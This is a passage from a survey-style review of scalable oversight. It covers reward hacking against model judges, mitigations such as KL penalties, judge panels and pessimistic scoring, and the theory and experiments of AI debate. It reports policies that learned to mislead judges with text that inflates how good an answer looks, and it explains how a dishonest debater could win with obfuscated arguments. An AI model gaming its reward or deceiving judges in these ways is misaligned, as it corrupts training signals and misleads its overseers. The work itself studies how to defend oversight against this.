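Rewarding true answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges seem to have prevented it from improving. The smaller policy didn't measurably improve with true rewards either, but it didn't collapse. Larger judges from the same family held up better, though even the best judge accepted about half of all wrong answers by the end.

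Wang also showed how this can be mistaken for progress. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the small policy's accuracy on its training samples rose from 23% to 47%. In a check at step 50, most of the improvement came from the policy giving its preferred answer more consistently, and there was no detectable change in how often that answer was right.

Much stronger models show the same decline. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash policy against a weaker, fixed judge as the baseline for their work on debate. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily, while accuracy peaked early and then fell.

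### Judges that reason

A judge that reasons before giving a score might be harder to mislead. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on general requests, such as writing tasks, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used scores from 0 to 9 given by GPT-OSS-120B, the gold-standard judge, to train smaller Qwen3 judges, then trained three policies against the smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges gave only a score, while others reasoned first, and most of those that reasoned had learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning.

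The table shows how well some of the judges agreed with the gold-standard judge before policy training, and how the gold-standard judge scored the policies trained against them. Agreement is scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Gold-standard judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, score only | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
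| The same, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Fell late in training |
| 4 billion, reasoning, without imitation | 85.1 | Fell late in training |
| 4 billion, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8 billion, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

A training judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge before training doesn't predict how highly the gold-standard judge will rate the resulting policy. A larger score-only judge delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes other work in which reward models that reason did better on validation tests, but this advantage shrank and often reversed when the models were used to train a policy.

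The reasoning judges had only appeared to succeed. When Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of the high-scoring policies, they found that it consistently avoided doing the task and added text that misled the judge about the answer's quality. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to guard against this, but the judge still gave the answers high scores.

The same outputs also earned high scores from a different judge on a public benchmark. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers with those of a baseline model, this 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama policy, which had also learned to mislead judges, was trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. It scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%. GPT-4.1 is now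 an old model, and newer judges may not be misled by these outputs. Even so, a high benchmark score from a model judge is weak evidence of quality if the policy was trained against another model judge.

The method that Liu and colleagues took from Gao and colleagues therefore can't detect errors that both judges share, so a policy that exploits such an error looks successful. Testing QED-Nano's grader against Gemini's marks has the same weakness.

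### Why early stopping needs the truth

Kenton and colleagues point out that a developer without ground truth can't identify the best point to stop. The developer sees only the judge's score, which in the best-of-n example keeps rising from d = 1 to d = 3, although the true reward peaks at d = 2. A rough estimate of the peak would be good enough, since stopping at d = 1 or d = 3 still gives a true reward of 0.75 instead of 1, but the judge's score doesn't provide one. Testing on new questions doesn't help if the same judge marks the answers.

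A developer could find the peak on a task with known answers and stop after the same number of steps elsewhere, but the timing depends heavily on the judge. Wang measured how long it took each judge's rate of accepting wrong answers to rise 30% of the way from its initial value to 100%. For the smaller policy, this took about 13 steps with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge and 49 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies trained under reasoning judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores rose sharply, which a developer extrapolating from the first 700 steps would not have expected.

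A second judge can reveal that the answers are getting worse, unless it shares the first judge's errors, in which case its scores keep rising too. Reliable early stopping therefore requires someone to check whether the current policy's answers are correct, not only those it produced before training.

### Penalties for drifting from the starting model

Instead of stopping training, a developer can subtract a penalty of β from the reward for each unit of KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the most popular restraint in such training as of 2026. Its weakness is that it restrains good changes as much as bad ones. Suppose the judge overrates one answer by 3 points and scores an equally good answer correctly. If training reaches its optimum with β = 1, the probability of the overrated answer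 relative to the other rises by a factor of e³, or about 20. Raising β to 3 reduces that factor to about 2.7, but it equally reduces the factor for an answer that really is 3 points better.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner but didn't increase the true reward at a given KL divergence. They cautioned that this result could depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues found that a penalty didn't prevent the decline with score-only judges. The penalty limits the damage a faulty reward can do but "does not repair the proxy itself" (*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). It also needs a good starting policy. If that policy is poor, a strong penalty keeps it poor and a weak one lets it exploit the reward (*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback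 to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, 2025).

Some developers have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a method for training models on long chains of reasoning, omits it because such models need to move far from where they started. But *DAPO* also uses a program to check final answers, because policies tend to exploit reward models. Its success therefore doesn't show that the penalty can be dropped when a judge supplies the reward.

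### Using several judges

Averaging several judges' scores reduces the errors they don't share. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) calculate this benefit when a policy writes k answers and the panel picks the one it scores highest. The variance v of the panel's error is a single judge's variance divided by the number of effective votes, which is given by Kohli's formula. Under their assumptions about the errors, and ignoring any error that is the same for every answer to a question, the panel overrates the answer it picks by at most √(2v log k) on average. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of 0.5, five judges lower this limit by 23% compared with one judge, and infinitely many would lower it by only 29%.

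The judges' scores also can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If an answer were one point worse and every judge overrated it by one more point, the scores would be the same. In a test where five real judges picked answers to school mathematics problems, the panel chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not measurably beat a plain average. The model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so Afrin and Shihab don't generalise from this result.

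In a harder test, Zhou trained a policy against a panel, rewarding answers only if judges from three model families all accepted them. The panel accepted 41% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 73% afterwards, while the policy's accuracy did not improve. A fourth judge that took no part in training accepted 56% before and 85% afterwards, so the policy had found errors that judges in general tend to miss.

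Judges can also share mistaken doubts about correct answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that if judges share a doubt about a certain kind of answer, a policy trained on their verdicts learns to refuse questions that call for it, even when it could answer them correctly. Combining these judges into a panel doesn't remove the doubt, because they all share it.

Zhou had far more success by making the judge write its own answer before assessing the policy's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou merely told it to recompute the solution. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, which was accepted only if it matched the judge's. When this version provided the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during training.

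If the judge solves each problem independently and accepts only answers that exactly match its own, it can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong itself. The method therefore protects the reward best on tasks the judge could do itself. It succeeded in this experiment because the judge could solve 93% of the problems. A weak judge of computer programs did worse when it had to commit to its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong. The method also needs final answers that can match, which rules out proofs and most open-ended work.

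### Pessimistic scoring

Another approach is to give unfamiliar answers low scores until there is evidence that they are good. Suppose a reward model scores one answer at 8, give or take 1, and a less familiar one at 9, give or take 3. Subtracting the margins gives 7 and 6, so training favours the first answer. The policy then gains less from producing answers for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

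*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy trained on a pessimistic reward model did better without a KL penalty, whereas one trained on an ordinary reward model did better with it. One would expect this if pessimism had removed many of the errors that the penalty guards against. Aouad and colleagues cite a similar theoretical result that, if the labelled data cover the relevant answers well enough, a policy trained on a pessimistic reward succeeds in cases where one trained on the ordinary estimate can fail.

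It is hard to tell when a reward model's score is unreliable. Disagreement among judges is a common measure of uncertainty, but it is low when they all make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab tried two alternatives to averaging the panel's scores, taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement, but neither clearly did better. Such cautious scoring is also a problem for research, because it can mark down a valid proof whose method is new and therefore unfamiliar.

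### Updating the reward model during training

Fresh labels address the problem most directly, since they show how good the policy's current answers are. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the true reward becomes

d(a − b·log d + b·log k),

a gain of b·d·log k over a single stage. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, a single reward model brings the true reward back to zero at d of about 55. Four stages covering the same distance would give a true reward of about 19.

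This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the distances add up and that a and b stay the same in every stage, although DeepSeek's experience suggests that good labels get more expensive as the policy improves. If the experts miss a kind of error, each new reward model learns to accept it too.

Some methods update the reward model without a full new round of labelling. MetaRM learns from new critiques of examples that already have human feedback. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's changing internal states to the reward model so that it can adapt during training. In one of its examples, an ordinary reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Internal states can reveal this kind of change in a policy's answers, but someone still has to decide whether it is an improvement.

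## The theory of debate

A judge who overlooks an error may still recognise it once somebody points it out. In a debate, one model defends an answer, and another, the critic, is rewarded for convincing the judge that the answer is wrong. If the first model starts to exploit a mistake the judge tends to make, the critic can earn reward by exposing it. Researchers have tried to work out how much debate can extend what a judge is able to evaluate by proving theorems about idealised debates between two players, Alice and Bob.

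### Splitting a claim until the judge can check it

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the debate game. Two debaters see a question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, but neither debater has to defend a falsehood, since both may give the same answer.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds better to the judge. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side has no reply left that would change the judge's mind. The debaters never discuss Bali's beaches, because each only has to answer the other's last point. A short debate can therefore settle a question with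 very many possible arguments, if both debaters choose their best ones.

A claim that is too large to check needs a more structured game, in which Alice splits it into sub-claims, Bob picks one to contest, and Alice splits that one in turn, until the judge can check what is left. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below a 100-digit number. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice splits that half in two. After about 330 rounds, one number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

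Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible. The researchers consider it an empirical question whether the claim holds for a particular judge and subject.

### What a judge with limited time can settle

Computer scientists usually treat a task as manageable if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, which they call polynomial time. Let H be a judge who works within that limit. Alone, H can settle only questions that are easy to answer. With one debater's help, H can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a very large sudoku. With two debaters, Alice wins on question q if she has a statement x that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies:

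there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns can also grow polynomially, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include finding the best move in any board game with a reasonable limit on the number of moves.

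The limit on memory matters because it keeps the memory's contents at any moment short enough to write down. Suppose a computation takes 2^100 steps. Alice states its result and what the memory contained halfway through. Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this on that half. After 100 halvings they disagree about one step, which the judge can check.

The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation of a million simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads 23 bits, 20 to identify this operation and 3 for its result and two inputs. The paper proves that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's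 length.

These results assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In the prime-counting debate, Alice must know the true count to tell the truth, and Bob must know which half is wrong, so both must be able to solve a problem far beyond the judge. The judge must also be right about the final step. Irving and colleagues offer the PSPACE result only as an analogy and note that the halving method fails for random processes. A dishonest Alice could choose the random events so that each step looked plausible but the outcome was extremely unlikely.

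### Flaws that neither side can find

Debaters with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong somewhere without being able to say where. This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020) after trying out debate with human debaters and judges.

One of their examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that such a number has factors without finding them. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks a number X and splits her claim into two, that there are no prime factors below X and that there are none above it. Bob runs the test and knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if he could always tell which half of a range contained a factor, he could find the factor by repeated halving, and nobody knows an efficient way to factor such a number.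 If Bob guesses at each split, his chance of ending on a false claim is less than one in 2^1,000. The judge will therefore almost certainly check a true claim and declare Alice the winner.

The judge can't solve this by believing Bob when he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, correct argument. Checking some of the steps is unlikely to tell the two arguments apart, because almost every step in the false one is also right.

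Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might learn to distrust arguments like the one about factors, but their experience with physics questions is more worrying. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying, and they found no obvious way to distinguish these arguments from honest ones. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, assumes that it is true, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the sub-claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. At least one of Alice's premises is therefore almost certainly false, but neither she nor Bob needs to know which.

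Honest experts can have trouble too, since their trust in an answer may rest on long experience that they can't break down into steps a layperson could check. In one honest argument that Barnes and Christiano laid out, the largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater in such cases, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

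They concluded that when debaters are limited, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it has many flaws. Later protocols have used both approaches.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires Alice to write out her complete argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob reads it and points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. An obfuscated argument no longer works, because Bob can go through the steps one at a time and predict how people would judge each one.

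The guarantee is that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't depend on the length of the argument.

People may disagree about a step, so Alice states how likely a person is to accept it. Suppose she is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out and estimates that 75% of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob challenges her estimate, human raters assess the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%. If nobody challenges the step, the debaters draw its outcome at random using her probability. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they keep only the fractional part of the sum. The result is random if either of them picked at random, so a dishonest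 Alice can't choose the outcome.

This version only works for arguments that don't magnify small errors too much. If no probability in the argument is off by more than δ, the probability of the final answer must be off by at most Kδ. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of K, but not with the argument's length. Even with K = 1, the published protocol would collect 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million, human judgements on the disputed step. A practical version could presumably use far fewer, since these constants were chosen to make a proof work.

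A more fundamental drawback is that Alice has to write out her whole argument. For a long contract, that means justifying every passage before Bob has objected to anything, whereas in the original game she only had to expand the parts he contested. The method also works only for problems that have a complete argument of manageable length.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate returns to splitting claims but doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. The protocol dates from 2025, but three of the researchers later found and corrected an error in its main theorem.

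Bob starts by giving the main claim a probability p of being true. Alice says whether p is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims. Bob then assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false sub-claims. These imply a new probability m for the original claim, and Alice's average reward for the round is

w × a × (m − p),

where a is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 otherwise. If p is 40% and m is 70%, she earns 0.3w for saying "too low" and loses 0.3w for saying "too high". She then picks one of the sub-claims, and the process repeats. In the last round, a human verdict takes the place of m. The weight w rises from round to round, so the comparison with human judgement counts most.

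Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime and splits the possible values of its smallest factor into ten ranges. Bob knows that exactly one range contains the factor, but not which. He can give each range a 90% chance of not containing it while giving the main claim a probability of zero. To earn much, Alice would have to find a probability that is badly wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. She will probably pick a range that doesn't contain it, where Bob's 90% is only 10 points too low. If she splits that range into ten again, he can give each part a 99% chance of not containing the factor and be off by only one point.

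The protocol needs arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call ρ-stable, meaning that if each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. A conclusion that needs all ten of its sub-claims has ρ = 10. If each sub-claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, and exactly one of the ten is wrong in any given case, the conclusion is always wrong.

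If Alice has a stable argument and can answer all its sub-claims, she can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d rounds of splitting, whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to roughly that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. This limit holds even if her arguments are unstable, so instability can cause the protocol to reject true claims but doesn't help false ones.

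However, some true claims have only unstable arguments. For example, a mathematical proof that needs all of its 100 steps has ρ = 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Bob may also need a lot of computation. The bound on the size of his strategy includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is about a billion for 10 sub-claims and more than 10^89 for 99, so the guarantee is useful only when Alice splits each claim into a few parts.

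### Random checks of robust arguments

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, handle the same class of problems with a simpler protocol:

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Under a rule agreed in advance, her answers must imply the claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above a fixed limit ρ, Alice loses.
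3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and Alice has to split that one.
4. After d rounds, a human judge checks the remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice lists 66 that she says do. A majority is 50, so if the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 papers support it and at least 17 of her 66 are wrongly listed. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, slightly more than one in four, of finding a false sub-claim, even if he doesn't know which papers Alice is lying about.

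If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single wrongly listed paper makes her claim false. Checking one paper at random would find the error only 2% of the time, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be certain of finding it.

Li and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Each sub-claim i gets a nonnegative weight t_i, so that any set of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has total weight at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of these weights, and Bob picks sub-claim i with probability t_i divided by that sum. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form one of these sets, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ when the sensitivity is at most ρ. With 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17 and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 papers, each gets a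 weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50. Only the first argument is therefore within a limit of ρ = 4.

The protocol saves more work when sub-claims need to be split again. Suppose each claim depends on a majority of 99 smaller ones, down to a depth of 3. The full tree then has 99³, or 970,299, final claims. If Alice's main claim is false, each run of the protocol has at least a one in four chance of following a false claim at each level, so it catches her with probability at least (1/4)³, or 1/64. About 190 independent runs give at least a 95% chance of catching her at least once.

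| Papers Alice says support the claim | 66 of 99 | 50 of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest false sub-claims if she is wrong | 17 | 1 |
| Chance that one random check finds a false sub-claim | At least 1 in 4 | At least 1 in 50 |
| Chance of catching her in one run at depth 3 | At least 1 in 64 | At least 1 in 125,000 |
| Runs for a 95% chance of catching her | About 190 | About 374,000 |

In the first case, the human judge gives about 190 verdicts instead of 970,299. Alice has to answer 297 sub-claims per run, or about 56,000 in total.

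Li and colleagues defend the limit on sensitivity by arguing that a conclusion is suspect if it depends on fuzzy human judgements and would change if any one of them changed. This argument is reasonable for a survey of the literature, but less so for a proof, because people can often check each step with near certainty.

### Honesty against any opponent

Li and colleagues' protocol also gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. Honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that each debater does best by following the honest instructions whatever the other does. Bob can work out his probabilities from the argument without knowing how Alice tends to behave.

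Prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty only in a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response to it. Bob has a good response to every dishonest strategy of Alice's, but different strategies may require different responses. A developer therefore has to keep Bob's training ahead of Alice's, for example by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. If Bob falls behind, Alice may gain reward from lies that would have failed against a better-trained opponent.

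Prover-estimator debate's guarantee limits Alice's average reward over a collection of questions, so she could still be dishonest about a small fraction of them. Li and colleagues' guarantee applies to each question separately, so repeated runs will probably expose a false answer to even one unusual but important question.

### The limit on black-box judgement

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better without more information about human judgement. They treat it as a black box, which takes a question and returns an answer but reveals nothing about how it reached that answer. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final claims are all different. To reach the right verdict with an error rate of at most ε, Bob and the judge together must consult the black box at least

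(1 − 2ε)ρ^d

times. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 5%, this is 58, while the example used about 190. The bound also counts the times Bob consults his own knowledge of how people would judge a claim. It therefore doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the judge checks very little but Bob may have to go through the entire argument.

The bound holds because reversing a few answers can overturn a sensitive conclusion. If Bob and the judge check too few answers, there is always a set they are unlikely to check whose reversal would change the conclusion. The original debate game could avoid this only under the assumption that Bob already knew where the flaw was.

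Further progress therefore requires human judgements to be structured so that one answer reveals something about others. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows how much such structure could help. Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate requires two equally able models, at least one of them truthful, and they design protocols in which a single model convinces the judge. If the answers follow a simple algebraic formula (a low-degree polynomial), the judge needs to look up only one of them. This may be useful for checking computations that use a database, because a database can be put into that form, but nobody has shown that human judgement can be. The paper also gives protocols for conclusions that stay the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong, a condition closely related to Li and colleagues' limit on sensitivity.

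### Assumptions that no theorem supplies

All these protocols end with a small claim that the judge is supposed to get right. In the example with 190 runs, suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true final claims at random. An honest Alice would then lose at least one run 85% of the time, so a single loss would no longer prove that she lied. One could instead compare her loss rate with an honest debater's. But if the judge gets 10% of final claims wrong, an honest Alice loses 10% of her runs and a dishonest one may lose as few as 11.25%. Telling them apart with 95% reliability would take roughly 6,600 runs.

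Asking several people about each final claim would reduce random errors but not shared ones. If people consistently accept a certain kind of false claim, Alice can try to construct arguments that lead only to claims of that kind, and more runs won't expose her. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open how to extend their guarantee to human judgements that are simply wrong on some questions. Irving and colleagues had earlier suggested that people might reject sound arguments against their existing beliefs.

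The theorems also don't establish which real questions have robust arguments, and honesty may not be the best strategy on those that don't. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. An honest Alice loses immediately, because her argument is too sensitive. If she falsely says that 66 papers fail to support it, 17 of those 66 answers are wrong, but a single random check catches her only about a quarter of the time. A developer who rewarded her for winning individual runs would be training her to lie. One remedy would be to let her say that she has no robust argument either way. Irving and colleagues proposed a similar rule for the original game, under which the judge would reward a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if the debater could show that the admission was justified.

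Finally, a theorem about the best strategy doesn't guarantee that training will find it. At depth 3, a dishonest Alice may win up to 63 of every 64 runs, while an honest one with a robust argument wins them all, so training may have to rely on a difference in win rate of less than two percentage points. Irving and colleagues also worried that debaters could alternate between honesty and lying. Once both had become honest, they would no longer encounter lies and might forget how to expose them, so one could start lying again and win for a while.

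## Debate as an aid to a weaker judge

The theorems about debate assume better players, and often better judges, than developers have today. Researchers have tested the more modest idea that a weaker judge gives more accurate verdicts after reading an argument between two existing models. They prompted the models to argue, without training them to win.

### What to compare debate with

A debate gives the judge a stronger model's arguments and objections to them. To measure what the objections add, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. Consultancy also resembles how people use chatbots. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer often hears only from that model.

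Whether debate outperforms consultancy depends heavily on who chooses the consultant's answer. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of two-choice questions correctly, and the judge believes whatever a single consultant argues. If the experimenter assigns the consultant's answer by coin toss, the judge is right 50% of the time. In open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it believes, the judge is right 80% of the time. A debate that leaves the judge right 70% of the time is 20 points more accurate than consultancy with random assignment and 10 points less accurate than open consultancy.

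Most early experiments assigned debaters the answers they had to defend, which makes debate look better than it is. Assignment is still useful for studying the worst case, in which a model argues as persuasively for wrong answers as for right ones. But a developer deciding whether to use a critic needs to know whether debate beats both open consultancy and the judge working alone.

### Finding evidence and checking reasoning

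Many early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Debates of one or two turns between people didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) then had people who had read the text argue before judges who could see only the passages the debaters quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Many errors in consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

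Debate didn't help in that experiment when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models did help weaker judges on the same kind of task, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arguing, and some of the judges were much weaker models. Judges did better with debate than with assigned consultancy on every task. When only the debaters could read an article, judges also did better with debate than alone, but judges who could read the article did at least as well without a debate. When judges and debaters saw the same material, debate gave judges little or no advantage over working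 alone.

This difference suggests that much of the early benefit came from debaters finding evidence for the judge. A debater who claims that a character lied can quote the sentence that proves it. The judge can understand the quotation at once but couldn't have found it without access to the text. If the judge already has all the material, the debater has to explain why an inference fails, and a judge too weak to notice the flaw may not be able to follow the explanation. Checking a proof is usually like this, because the judge can already see every step.

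Kenton and colleagues suggest that their judges may have had little practice at judging, since developers train models mostly to answer questions. They also found a benefit of debate that average accuracy can hide. In open consultancy, the judge was equally likely to accept the consultant's chosen answer whether it was right or wrong. When a second model argued against that answer, the judge accepted slightly fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones.

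If the verdicts are to serve as rewards, it matters whether the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose 80% of a policy's answers are right and a judge accepts 85% of all answers, right or wrong. A fifth of the accepted answers are then wrong, the same share as among all the answers. If debate leads the judge to accept 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, the share falls to about 14%.

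### Judges who start with a false belief

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment had no strong opinion about the questions beforehand. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects and recruited people so that about half started with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements, without access to any hidden text.

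Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is encouraging because the judges needed more than quotations from a text they couldn't see. But the consultant argued for an assigned answer, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With only about 90 people judging debates and 80 judging consultancies, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance.

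Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Gemma 3, a small model with 4 billion parameters, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most other models showed no significant change. When Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%, and when they told it to hold a true one, debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4%. Debate therefore seems to have strengthened whichever belief the model started with, although a model told to hold a belief may just be following instructions.

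### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate against open consultancy on tasks where the judge sees everything:

1. A proposer solves a problem and presents its answer.
2. A critic, which is another copy of the same model, reads the answer and decides whether to agree with it.
3. The proposer and the critic make two rounds of speeches.
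4. A weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct.

Consultancy leaves out the critic. In two formats without speeches, the judge sees either the answer alone or the answer with the critic's first assessment.

The tasks were 976 programming problems, with hidden tests as the ground truth, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A later update, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added more than 700 mathematics problems with definite answers. The table gives the judge's macro-F1, multiplied by 100.

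| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | GPT-OSS-120B / GPT-OSS-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
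| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | GPT-OSS-120B / GPT-OSS-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On code and puzzles, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. A simpler judge prompt reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pairing on code to about 7 points, so Elasky and colleagues report an overall range of 7 to 16 points.

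Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. The published error rates imply that the larger Qwen judge accepted about 61% of wrong programs after consultancy and 33% after debate. On the puzzles, the figure fell from roughly 49% to 22% for the Gemini judge and from 70% to 47% for the Claude judge. The judges rejected about as many correct answers after debate as after consultancy. Even with debate, a policy trained on these verdicts would still be rewarded for many wrong answers.

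### Two conditions

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps only if the critic offers what they call a usable advantage. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims.

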